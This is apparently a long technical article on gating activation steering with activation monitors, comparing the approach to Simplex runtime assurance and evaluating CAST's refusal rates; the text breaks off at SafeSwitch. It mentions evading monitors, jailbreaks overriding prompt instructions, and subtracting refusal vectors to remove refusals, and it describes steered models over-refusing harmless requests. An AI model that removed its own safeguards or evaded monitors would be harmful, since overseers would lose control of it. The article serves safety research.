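# Conditional activation steering as a runtime safety switch for language models

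## Activation steering, monitors and the question of when to intervene

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by editing the numbers it computes while it produces an answer. It leaves the trained weights and the user's request unchanged. A developer might use it to make a model refuse dangerous requests more often or flatter its users less. The edit also affects answers that had nothing wrong with them, so some researchers keep it switched off until a second component, a monitor, detects risk. Most experiments use open models of roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), because steering requires access to a model's internals and the companies behind the strongest models rarely give outsiders that access.

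### From tokens to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector the model computes for a token at a given layer is that token's activation at that layer. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer does two things. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Both add their result to the activation instead of replacing it, so that, leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation:

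h_mid = h + attention(h, earlier tokens)

h_next = h_mid + feedforward(h_mid)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Anything added to it at layer 14 is still part of the sum at layer 32, unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

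At each layer, attention also needs a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026, *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*). The model compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. A past token's keys and values do not change as the text grows, so the model stores them in a key-value cache. It fills the cache in one go when it reads the prompt, then extends it by one token at a time as it writes.

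Steering changes what the model stores in its KV cache. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes an edit at one layer as spreading up through the later layers of the same token and forward into future tokens, which draw on keys and values computed from the edited activations. If someone stops steering halfway through an answer, those keys and values remain in the cache.

### Making a steering vector

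A steering vector is a direction in activation space that someone adds or removes to change a model's behaviour. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) describe an early and very simple way to make one in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran the model on the words "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. When they added the resulting vector, a model that had continued "I hate you because" with an insult produced a declaration of love.

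A direction computed from one pair of prompts is noisy. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs. The prompts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the final answer letter, with one letter standing for the behaviour and the other for its opposite, so most of what was specific to the question cancelled out. The general method, called difference of means, takes the average activation over examples that show the behaviour and subtracts the average over examples that do not.

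Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,096. Two harmful requests give (3, 0) and (5, 4), whose mean is (4, 2). Two harmless requests give (2, 4) and (0, −2), whose mean is (1, 1). The steering vector is v = (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1). Steering replaces an activation h with

h' = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A new request with activation (1, 2) moves to (2.5, 2.5) at α = 0.5 and to (4, 3) at α = 1. A negative α pushes the other way.

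Chat models already refuse most harmful requests, so a vector pointing from harmless towards harmful requests can work as a refusal switch. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) built such vectors for 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding the vector at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions.

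Arditi and colleagues also used directional ablation, which deletes a direction instead of adding one, at every layer and every token. If r is the steering vector rescaled to length 1, ablation computes h' = h − (h·r)r, where h·r measures how far h extends along r. In the example, the part of (1, 2) that lies along v is (1.5, 0.5), and ablation leaves (−0.5, 1.5), which is at right angles to v. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the strength of ablation can't be adjusted, because it always removes this part completely. Ablation may also leave an activation the model can't use, and one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense.

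### What a larger α does

At moderate strengths, steering appears to change the model's character. Panickssery and colleagues told Llama 2 7B that people should eat only dessert. With a sycophancy vector at α = 2, the model called this a great idea, and at α = −2 it politely explained why it could not recommend the diet. Both human readers and a GPT-4 judge rated the text as worse at larger values, so the researchers capped the range.

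The two-dimensional example shows why there has to be a limit. Suppose two unrelated requests have activations (1, 2) and (2, −1), which are at right angles to each other. At α = 100 they become (301, 102) and (302, 99). Rescaled to length 1, which is roughly what normalisation does, they are (0.95, 0.32) and (0.95, 0.31), so the two requests are almost indistinguishable. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove that the output probabilities of real transformers also approach a limit as α grows, and that this limit depends only on the vector, not on the prompt. When they steered towards joy at α = 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "joyful" and "laughter".

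For small α, they derive a different law in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. The error in predicting ordinary text grows with the square of α, so doubling a small α roughly quadruples the added error. They measured the error on a million tokens of web text, using models of up to 8 billion parameters, and found the predicted U-shaped curve around zero. The curve is an average over general text, so a particular skill can still improve. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning baselines, on two Gemma 2 models. Weak steering sometimes raised scores it was not meant to affect, but side effects generally grew with the intended effect.

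Model outputs can quickly lose coherence as steering strength (α) increases. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added vectors at sixteen layers of Qwen3.5-27B at once. All 313 answers were coherent at α = 1, but only 63 were at α = 3 and 4 at α = 5. In *Model vs. User* (2026), Llama-8B's coherence dropped sharply between α = 3 and α = 4, while Llama-70B's declined gradually and was severely degraded at α = 5. Larger values of α also did not reliably produce larger shifts in behaviour.

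These numbers don't carry over to other studies, because the effect of a given α depends on the length of v, the layer and the number of layers. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), α = 0.5 was too much for a 1-billion-parameter Llama, whereas Turner and colleagues treat anything below 15 as ordinary.

Writing an instruction into the prompt is a strong alternative to steering for general control of style and topic. Yang and colleagues found no steering method that achieved a stronger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects. The case for steering as a safety measure is that it may be harder for adversarial users to override. Wu (2025) notes in *On representation steering* that jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, can override an instruction in the prompt. The user's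 text cannot directly delete a vector that the operator adds inside the model, though it may still counteract the vector's effect.

### Monitors and their errors

A monitor is a classifier that scores how risky the current context is. It can be a second language model that reads the conversation, but that may double the running cost. A cheaper kind reads activations that the monitored model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed such monitors, which it now uses in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

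The simplest version is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products, averages the sums over the tokens and compares the result with a threshold. In the two-dimensional example, with weights (2, −1) and a threshold of 4, the harmful requests (3, 0) and (5, 4) both score 6. The harmless requests (2, 4) and (0, −2) score 0 and 2, so the monitor classifies all four correctly.

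The steering vector would have been a worse detector. With (3, 1) as the weights, the harmless request (2, 4) scores 10 and the harmful request (3, 0) scores 9, so no threshold can flag the harmful request without also flagging the harmless one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) shows the same problem in real models, where activations can overlap heavily along the steering direction even though a linear classifier separates them fairly well. The best direction for detecting a behaviour can therefore differ from the vector for changing it.

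Real monitors make mistakes, and two rates describe them. The true positive rate is the share of risky cases that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Here is an invented monitor at work on 1,000 requests:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

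The monitor's true positive rate is 18/20, or 90%, and its false positive rate is 49/980, or 5%. Only 18 of its 67 flags, about 27%, are correct, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. If half of the 1,000 requests were harmful, the same monitor would flag 450 harmful and 25 harmless ones, and 95% of its flags would be correct. Test sets often have a balance like this, unlike real traffic. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that misuse is rare in the world but common in a benchmark built to study it.

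Raising the threshold lowers both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, or at best leaves one unchanged, so someone has to decide which kind of error is worse. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of the two error types, with false alarms weighted more heavily. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* instead sets a limit on false alarms and maximises detection within that limit.

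### The recurring tests

Five benchmarks are common in this literature. MMLU measures general knowledge and problem-solving with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GSM8K measures arithmetic reasoning with multi-step, school-level word problems. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge answers to open-ended instructions, usually against those of a reference model. XSTest measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. HarmBench provides harmful requests and a classifier for the answers, which are used to calculate the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that obtain a harmful answer.

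Researchers usually measure how much quality or accuracy a model loses on harmless tasks under steering with MMLU, GSM8K or AlpacaEval. The way a benchmark is scored can make a loss look small. Panickssery and colleagues report that steering did not significantly affect Llama 2 13B on MMLU. The average probability of the right answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, depending on the vector. But they had cut the questions down to two options, so guessing would score 0.50, and a fall from 0.63 to 0.57 removes almost half of the model's margin over chance.

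### When to steer

Haider (2026) observes in *GAPS* that conventional steering adds the same vector at every step of an answer, whether or not the context calls for it. This uniform steering degrades harmless answers. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal vector, one of the models they tested declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) steered a small Qwen model, which then would not name two countries that use the euro. Steering can also cause damage other than refusal. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tracked 67 behaviours in three open models and found that steering one commonly changed others.

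Researchers differ on whether steering should wait for a monitor. Lee and colleagues' method, CAST, adds the refusal vector only when the prompt's activations match a chosen category. This gated steering is either fully on or fully off. It resembles the Simplex architecture in control engineering, where a monitor switches control of a machine to a simpler, trusted controller. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) proposes graded steering, whose strength varies continuously with the input. Others would always steer. Still others would stop the output instead of steering when the monitor fires. In the design that Kramár and colleagues describe, a score above the threshold can trigger a misuse mitigation in place of the model's answer.

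## Runtime assurance in control engineering and what its guarantee assumes

Gated steering resembles Simplex, a type of runtime assurance. In runtime assurance, a trusted fallback controller takes over before the machine breaks a safety limit. For some machines, engineers can prove that this keeps the machine safe whatever the main, unverified controller does. The proof depends on assumptions about the machine and its surroundings, and language models satisfy few of them.

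### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered Simplex, a design in which an advanced controller does the actual work, such as driving a car, and a baseline controller serves as the fallback. The advanced controller may be a neural network, a complicated piece of software or a human being. It performs well, but nobody has verified it, that is, shown by proof or exhaustive testing that it meets its safety requirements. The baseline controller is simple enough to verify and may do nothing except brake. A decision module sits between the two controllers and the machine. It checks the machine's state and the advanced controller's latest command, then passes on either that command or the fallback's.

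Runtime assurance is attractive because engineers only have to verify the simple parts. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that this work doesn't grow as the advanced controller becomes more complex and needn't be repeated when engineers update that controller. Commercial aviation rules require evidence of safety for any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, which is very hard to provide for a neural network directly. Hobbs and colleagues still advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job, because the extra components add cost, can themselves fail and give attackers more targets.

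*A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA, 2024) presents a general version of Simplex written in PVS, a program for checking mathematical proofs. The safety proof applies to any system built as an instance of this general version, even if the advanced controller is a black box. The paper's example is an automatic braking system for a vehicle.

### Admissible and recoverable states

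A machine's state is the quantities that determine what it can do next, such as its position and speed. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, call a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. A state is recoverable if the fallback, taking over from that state, can keep the machine in recoverable states forever. Every recoverable state is admissible, but some admissible states are not recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but it is not recoverable because no brakes could stop the car in time.

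The decision module therefore has to switch to the fallback while the machine's state is still recoverable. If it waited until the machine reached the limit, the fallback could no longer prevent a crash.

Take a vehicle heading for a wall at 20 m/s, with a fallback that brakes at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v² / (2 × braking) = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m

At this speed, the recoverable states are those at least 40 m from the wall. Suppose the decision module runs every 0.1 s and finds the vehicle 41 m away. The state is still recoverable, but the vehicle will travel 2 m before the next check. If it starts braking then, at 39 m, it will hit the wall at about 3 m/s. The decision module must therefore switch as soon as it finds the vehicle closer than 42 m, plus a margin for whatever the calculation leaves out.

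This calculation ignores the possibility that the advanced controller may issue a bad command between checks. If the vehicle can accelerate at 3 m/s², then after 0.1 s it could be going 20.3 m/s and need 41.2 m to stop, so the threshold rises to about 43.2 m. In general, Mehmood and colleagues shrink the recoverable set by the worst change possible in one time step and switch when the system is outside the smaller set. They require a larger margin before returning control to the advanced controller, which prevents chattering, or rapid switching between the two controllers.

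The recoverable set also depends on the fallback. Better brakes enlarge it, and so does a fallback that can swerve.

For an aircraft or a walking robot, engineers may be unable to write the recoverable set as a formula. The decision module can instead check a proposed command by simulation while the machine is running. It predicts the state the command would lead to and simulates the fallback from there. If the simulated path breaks no limit and ends somewhere known to be safe, the module lets the command through. The weakness of this method is that predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach.

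*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses the same technique to remove the need for a verified fallback. The fallback generates a sequence of commands, and the decision module simulates the sequence and stores it if it is safe. If a new sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the machine follows the last stored sequence. In one simulation, neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands flew 15 aircraft across a circle, and the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. The method still needs an accurate model of the system.

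In the same work, the researchers note that safety alone is trivial to achieve, since a decision module could reject every new command. They therefore also prove a property they call transparency, which means that the advanced controller keeps control at every step if both controllers perform well and the checks are as good as possible. A language model that refused every request would be trivially safe but not transparent in this sense.

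### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has flown on US Air Force F-16 fighters since 2014. In this system, the pilot is the unverified controller. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

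The system uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain map. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began, and intervenes when that path comes within a safety buffer of the ground. The F-16's fallback is always a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. The system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear. Engineers can verify a single manoeuvre in advance, and pilots recognise it from their training, although an escape optimised for each situation might save some height.

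Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, so false alarms were the main worry. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore required the system first to do no harm, then not to interfere, and then to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues consider this ranking critical to the system's acceptance.

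Researchers ran a study in 1995 to decide how late an intervention should come. Pilots flew at the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers measured how many seconds were left at that point before a recovery would only just scrape the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An intervention with less time left does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

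Other rules limit the harm the system can do. It stays off during landing and aerial refuelling. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose smaller buffers for low flying or turn the system off. It also disables itself when a component it relies on fails, because a faulty navigation unit could cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

Testing of the automatic ground collision avoidance system ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* in the US Air Force's *Airman Magazine*. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in service, NEWSru.co.il reports in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). That count may be out of date or incomplete, since The Aviationist's *U.S. Air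 Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) had already given the Air Force's own total as 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this kind.

These figures all come from organisations that built or use the system, and the totals count only successes. Calculating true and false positive rates would also require the number of missed collisions and unnecessary pull-ups in service. Still, Auto GCAS can predict a crash from the laws of motion and a map, an advantage that no monitor of a language model has. This lets it wait until almost the last moment and still be right.

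### Switching at the boundary or correcting before it

A Simplex switch is a least-restrictive filter. It does nothing while the state is safely recoverable, then replaces the command completely at the boundary of the recoverable states. A control barrier function intervenes more gradually, correcting the command more as the state approaches the boundary.

A barrier function b measures how far the state is from the edge of the recoverable set. It is positive inside the set and zero at the edge. Writing ḃ for its rate of change, the filter only allows commands that satisfy

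ḃ ≥ −βb

where β is a positive constant. Far from the edge, b is large and may fall quickly. As b shrinks, the permitted rate of fall shrinks with it, and at b = 0 it is zero. It follows that b can never fall below its starting value times e^(−βt), so a machine that starts inside the set stays inside. From the commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the advanced controller asked for.

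For the vehicle, a natural choice of b is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, b = d − v²/10. If a is the acceleration, negative when braking, then ḃ = −v − va/5. At v = 20 m/s and β = 1 per second, the condition becomes

a ≤ b/4 − 5

Ignoring the delay between checks, the two filters treat the vehicle at 20 m/s as follows:

| Distance to wall | b | Least-restrictive filter | Control barrier function |
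| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 m | 40 m | No intervention | Allows acceleration up to 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | No intervention | Allows no acceleration |
| 50 m | 10 m | No intervention | Requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | Full braking, 5 m/s² | Full braking, 5 m/s² |

If a driver planned to brake hard at 45 m, the least-restrictive filter would not intervene, but the barrier function would already have slowed the car, making the ride smoother. Raising β makes the barrier function intervene later and more sharply. At β = 2, the car may hold its speed until it is 50 m from the wall. When Hobbs and colleagues simulated both kinds of filter on a similar problem, the barrier filters were slightly more cautious.

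Gated steering resembles the least-restrictive filter, and graded steering resembles the barrier function. BarrierSteer, a graded method, explicitly uses the barrier condition. The hard part in either case is finding the recoverable set. Engineers can derive this set for a car from the laws of motion, but using a threshold on a monitor's score as the set's boundary does not establish that it is the boundary.

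### What the guarantee rests on

The braking example shows how the guarantee can fail when an assumption does:

- **A known model of the dynamics.** On a wet road the brakes might manage only 4 m/s². The vehicle then needs 50 m to stop, and if it starts braking at 42 m it hits the wall at 8 m/s.
- **A measured state.** If the speedometer shows 20 m/s but the true speed is 21, the stopping distance is 44.1 m instead of 40.
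- **A verified fallback.** The calculation is worthless if the brakes fail.
- **A bounded delay.** Every additional 0.1 s before the brakes act uses up another 2 m.
- **Disturbances within assumed limits.** Engineers can allow for slopes and wind by planning for the worst case in some range. Outside that range the proof no longer applies.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-authored, formally states the requirements for its own design. Every action the check approves must be safe. There must be a set of states in which a safe action always exists and leads back into the set, and the system must start in that set. The safety software must also stay within the conditions for which its designers proved these properties.

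For a language model with a steering switch, the five assumptions look like this:

| Assumption | Closest counterpart | Does it hold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known model of the dynamics | The weights determine the probability of each next token | Partly. No known rule predicts from the activations whether an answer will become harmful |
| Measured state | Software can read the activations and the key-value cache exactly | Partly. The monitor can only estimate the risk from them |
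| Verified fallback | The steered model | No counterpart yet. Nobody has proved that a steered model avoids harmful answers |
| Bounded delay | The model can wait for the monitor before producing each token | Yes for computing time, but there is no bound on how many tokens pass before the score crosses the threshold |
| Disturbances within limits | User messages, documents and results from tools | No counterpart yet. An adversary can write almost anything |

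The monitor is a particular problem because being usually right does not satisfy the first requirement of Bansal and colleagues. The invented monitor in the previous section missed 2 of 20 harmful requests, and each miss leaves the unsteered model in control. No activation monitor comes with a proof comparable to the one for the laser-based obstacle detector in an earlier Simplex design for self-driving cars. That detector is guaranteed to detect any obstacle above a certain height, which increases with distance, and engineers can derive a safe maximum speed from this guarantee.

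Safety standards also normally bar the safety layer from using unverified machine-learning outputs, which an activation monitor relies on almost entirely. Bansal and colleagues work out when designers can relax this rule. Their main example is a lane detector that does not depend on the obstacle detector being supervised, so a fault in one does not spread to the other. An activation monitor lacks this independence because it reads the activations of the model it supervises.

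The five assumptions already depend on a definition of an admissible state. The vehicle's state is admissible when its distance is greater than zero. Nobody has a comparable formula for harmful answers, and the same paragraph of chemistry may be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another. Engineers therefore have to use a classifier instead, and whatever they prove about its score applies to actual harm only to the extent that the classifier is accurate.

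The choice of fallback also matters. A car keeps moving when its controller stops, but a language model produces no more text once it stops, so ending the answer is a reliable fallback if nothing harmful has reached the user and the model has taken no irreversible action. A steered model, by contrast, keeps writing and still draws on keys and values from before the switch.

An operator could instead imitate the simulation method by generating the steered continuation in the background and checking it before letting the model go on. This would take a lot of extra computation, and because models usually choose tokens partly at random, one harmless continuation would not show that the next would be too.

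Some researchers therefore aim for a weaker guarantee. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that agents, which are language models that act through tools or machines, lack the known dynamics that shielding assumes. Shielding is a form of runtime assurance for learned controllers. They propose separate layers to check the agent's plan, its surroundings and its physical actions, each with a guarantee that holds only with some probability. If each layer fails in at most 1% of cases, at least one fails in at most 3%. Even this weaker guarantee requires trustworthy estimates of the failure rates. Bensalem and colleagues list obtaining them from an agent's own runs as an open problem, because those runs are not independent samples from a fixed distribution.

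## The case for steering only when a monitor fires

The argument for gated steering is that it keeps most of the protection of uniform steering and puts the cost only on the answers that need protection. It has six premises:

1. Steering harms ordinary answers.
2. Risky contexts are rare.
3. A monitor can detect them in time.
4. Steering works once the monitor triggers it.
5. Switching does no harm of its own.
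6. An adversary cannot keep the monitor silent.

Later sections test these premises. If steering did not harm ordinary answers, an operator could steer every answer and avoid the problem of missed detections. If risky contexts were common, the monitor would fire most of the time and spare few answers. If steering often failed once triggered, the operator would do better to stop the output. Uniform steering avoids late detection, damage from switching and attacks on the monitor, so these problems count against conditional steering even if the steering vector is good.

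Researchers usually build a gate to keep steering from harming ordinary answers. *Detecting What Queries Seek* has the same goal but argues that existing gates are unreliable because they read the residual stream, where many kinds of information overlap. Its gate reads the output of the feed-forward networks instead.

The evidence that risky contexts are rare is indirect. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) tested five open models on three sets of prompts that tend to provoke bad replies. A classifier labeled between 0.4% and 14% of the replies offensive, depending on the model and the set. Ordinary users presumably send such prompts less often, so the share in real traffic should be lower. But the classifier detects only offensive language, so it would count a polite, accurate answer to a dangerous question as safe.

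*Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but* reports that even plain language models recognise unsafe prompts that they go on to answer. If so, a monitor can detect risk from information already in the activations, and the operator only has to add something that acts on it. The paper proposes a small classifier that sends flagged prompts to a separate, safer model. CAST, SafeSwitch and BRT-Align instead change how the original model runs, so they don't need a second one.

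### CAST: one check on the prompt

CAST, the method of Lee and colleagues, uses two kinds of vector. The behaviour vector is an ordinary steering vector for refusal. The condition vector, used for monitoring, is a direction in activation space that marks a category of prompts, such as harmful ones.

To make a condition vector for harmful prompts, the researchers had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of the 45 categories in Sorry-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They paired each one with a random instruction from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks such as naming the continent that Tunisia is in. They then ran the model they wanted to steer on all the prompts, averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens and subtracted the mean. The condition vector is the first principal component of these centered activations, the direction along which they vary most.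 Principal component analysis doesn't use the labels "harmful" and "harmless", so it finds the right direction only if that contrast is the largest one in the data.

The behaviour vector comes from the same calculation on different examples. The researchers combined 100 Alpaca instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals or helpful answers, and averaged the activations over the openings only.

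When a prompt arrives, CAST takes the activation h at one chosen layer and computes proj_c h, the part of h that lies along the condition vector c. It then measures the cosine similarity between h and that part. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The result decides whether to steer:

h' = h + αv if sim(h, proj_c h) > θ

h' = h otherwise

Here θ is the threshold and v is the behaviour vector, which CAST adds at other, usually deeper, layers.

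Suppose the condition vector c is (1, 0), and take the four two-dimensional requests from the first section. Each request's score is its cosine similarity with its own part along c. The harmful request (5, 4) has the part (5, 0) along c, so it scores 0.78. The harmful request (3, 0) lies entirely along c and scores 1. The harmless request (2, 4) scores 0.45, and the harmless request (0, −2) has no part along c, so its score counts as 0. Steering only when the score exceeds 0.6 therefore affects both harmful requests and neither harmless one.

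An activation of (−5, 4) would also score 0.78. The test measures how much of an activation lies along the condition vector, but not which way it points, so a high score does not have to mean "harmful". In some models the harmful prompts are the ones with low scores. (The actual implementation also squashes the numbers in the projection to between −1 and 1 before comparing, which changes the scores but not this symmetry.)

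The researchers therefore search by brute force over combinations of layer, threshold and direction of comparison, and keep the one that best separates the training prompts. For Hermes 2 Pro, a model built on Llama 3 8B, this was layer 7 and a similarity below 0.048. For Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, it was layer 2 and a similarity above 0.558. They chose the strength and layers of the behaviour vector by hand.

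"Best" in this search means the highest F1 score, which is

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses)

This score depends heavily on how common harmful prompts are. The hypothetical monitor from the first section, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, has an F1 score of 0.92 when half the requests are harmful and 0.41 when 2% are. Half the prompts in CAST's training set are harmful. A threshold that scores best on such a set can produce too many false alarms in ordinary traffic, so an operator would probably want a stricter one.

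CAST checks the condition only once, while the model reads the prompt. If the condition holds, CAST adds the behaviour vector in every later forward pass until the answer ends. This is a latch, a rule that keeps the fallback on once something has triggered it. A latch prevents chattering, or rapid switching on and off, and a single check adds almost no computation. However, CAST cannot react to anything after the prompt. If a harmless-looking request leads to a harmful answer, steering stays off, and if a false alarm turns steering on, it stays on until the answer ends.

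### What CAST achieved

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. With CAST, Hermes 2 Pro's refusals of harmful prompts rose from 19.3% to 83.3%, and its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.0% to 2.4%. The table gives the refusal rates for all seven models, including rates with the refusal vector always on.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, always steered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, always steered | Harmless, CAST |
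| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% | 100.0% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1% | 93.3% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 89.6% | 6.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8% | 99.1% | 83.3% | 2.4% | 98.6% | 3.0% |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% |
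| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |

For comparison, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained for safety, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones without steering. CAST brought several weaker models close to those rates without retraining, including NeuralDaredevil, a Llama 3 variant whose developer had removed its tendency to refuse.

The gate's benefit is clearest when few requests are harmful. If 20 of 1,000 requests were harmful, then at Hermes 2 Pro's rates, uniform steering would add about 16 refusals of harmful requests and about 890 refusals of harmless ones, compared with no steering. CAST would add about 13 refusals of harmful requests and 14 of harmless ones. It would therefore produce roughly three fewer correct refusals than uniform steering, but more than 870 fewer wrong ones. When the gate stays closed, CAST doesn't alter the model,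 so the answer is exactly what the unsteered model would have written.

The table also helps separate detection failures from steering failures. Hermes 2 Pro refused 98% of harmful prompts when the vector was always on, so the monitor probably missed most of the harmful prompts that the model answered under CAST. Danube answered almost a quarter of the harmful prompts even with the vector always on, and a perfect monitor would not have prevented those failures.

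The test was easy, though, because a request to name a continent looks nothing like a request for help with a crime, and a monitor can separate the two with only a crude measure of danger. The harmful training prompts were variations on prompts from Sorry-Bench, the benchmark that also supplied the test. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) later found that CAST refused 9% to 29% of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, although it reduced general accuracy far less than uniform steering did.

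Lee and colleagues' way of counting refusals may also make the method look better than it is. They counted an answer as a refusal if a classifier labelled it as one, or if it contained any item from a list that included "sorry", "illegal" and "harm". An answer that explained how to commit a crime and added that the act was illegal would have counted as a refusal.

### Rules made from several conditions

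An operator can combine condition vectors into rules. To test this, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite ordinary prompts into five categories: sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice. A request for three adjectives became a request for three steps in a heist. They made a condition vector for each category and joined the conditions with "or", so that a model would refuse a prompt that matched hate speech or legal opinions. Subtracting the refusal vector instead of adding it makes a model answer a category that it normally refuses. The researchers found that rules that add refusal for one category and remove it for another can interfere with each other, making the added refusals less reliable.

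Joining conditions with "or" also adds up their false alarms. If five conditions each flag 3% of harmless prompts, the combined rule may flag as many as 15%.

A rule can also be negated, so that a health assistant refuses every prompt that does not match the health condition. In the tests, models with such rules also refused prompts in categories that the researchers had not used to make the vectors, including gambling and malware. The rules worked best when the permitted category was very different from the others. For example, restricting a model to hate speech in one test blocked other topics more effectively than restricting it to legal opinions.

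A "not" rule is closer to Simplex than CAST's ordinary use is, because it makes the fallback the default. A health assistant with such a rule refuses unless it recognises the topic, so a missed match causes an unnecessary refusal instead of a harmful answer. The rule checks only the topic, so a question about how to poison someone may well match the health condition. This design suits narrow products, because a general-purpose assistant has no short list of permitted topics.

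A method that steers the model whether a prompt is labeled harmful or harmless carries the opposite risk. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) deals with languages that have little training data, in which models refuse harmful requests less reliably. Its method checks each prompt once, as CAST does, using a classifier. It adds a refusal direction taken from widely used languages if the prompt is labeled harmful and removes that direction if the prompt is labeled harmless. Removing it should reduce over-refusal, but a harmful prompt that the classifier misses could end up with less protection than it would have without steering.

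### SafeSwitch: a forecast of whether the model will comply

CAST steers a model when it classifies a prompt as harmful, even if the model was about to refuse anyway. *SafeSwitch* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a gate that takes the model's likely response into account.

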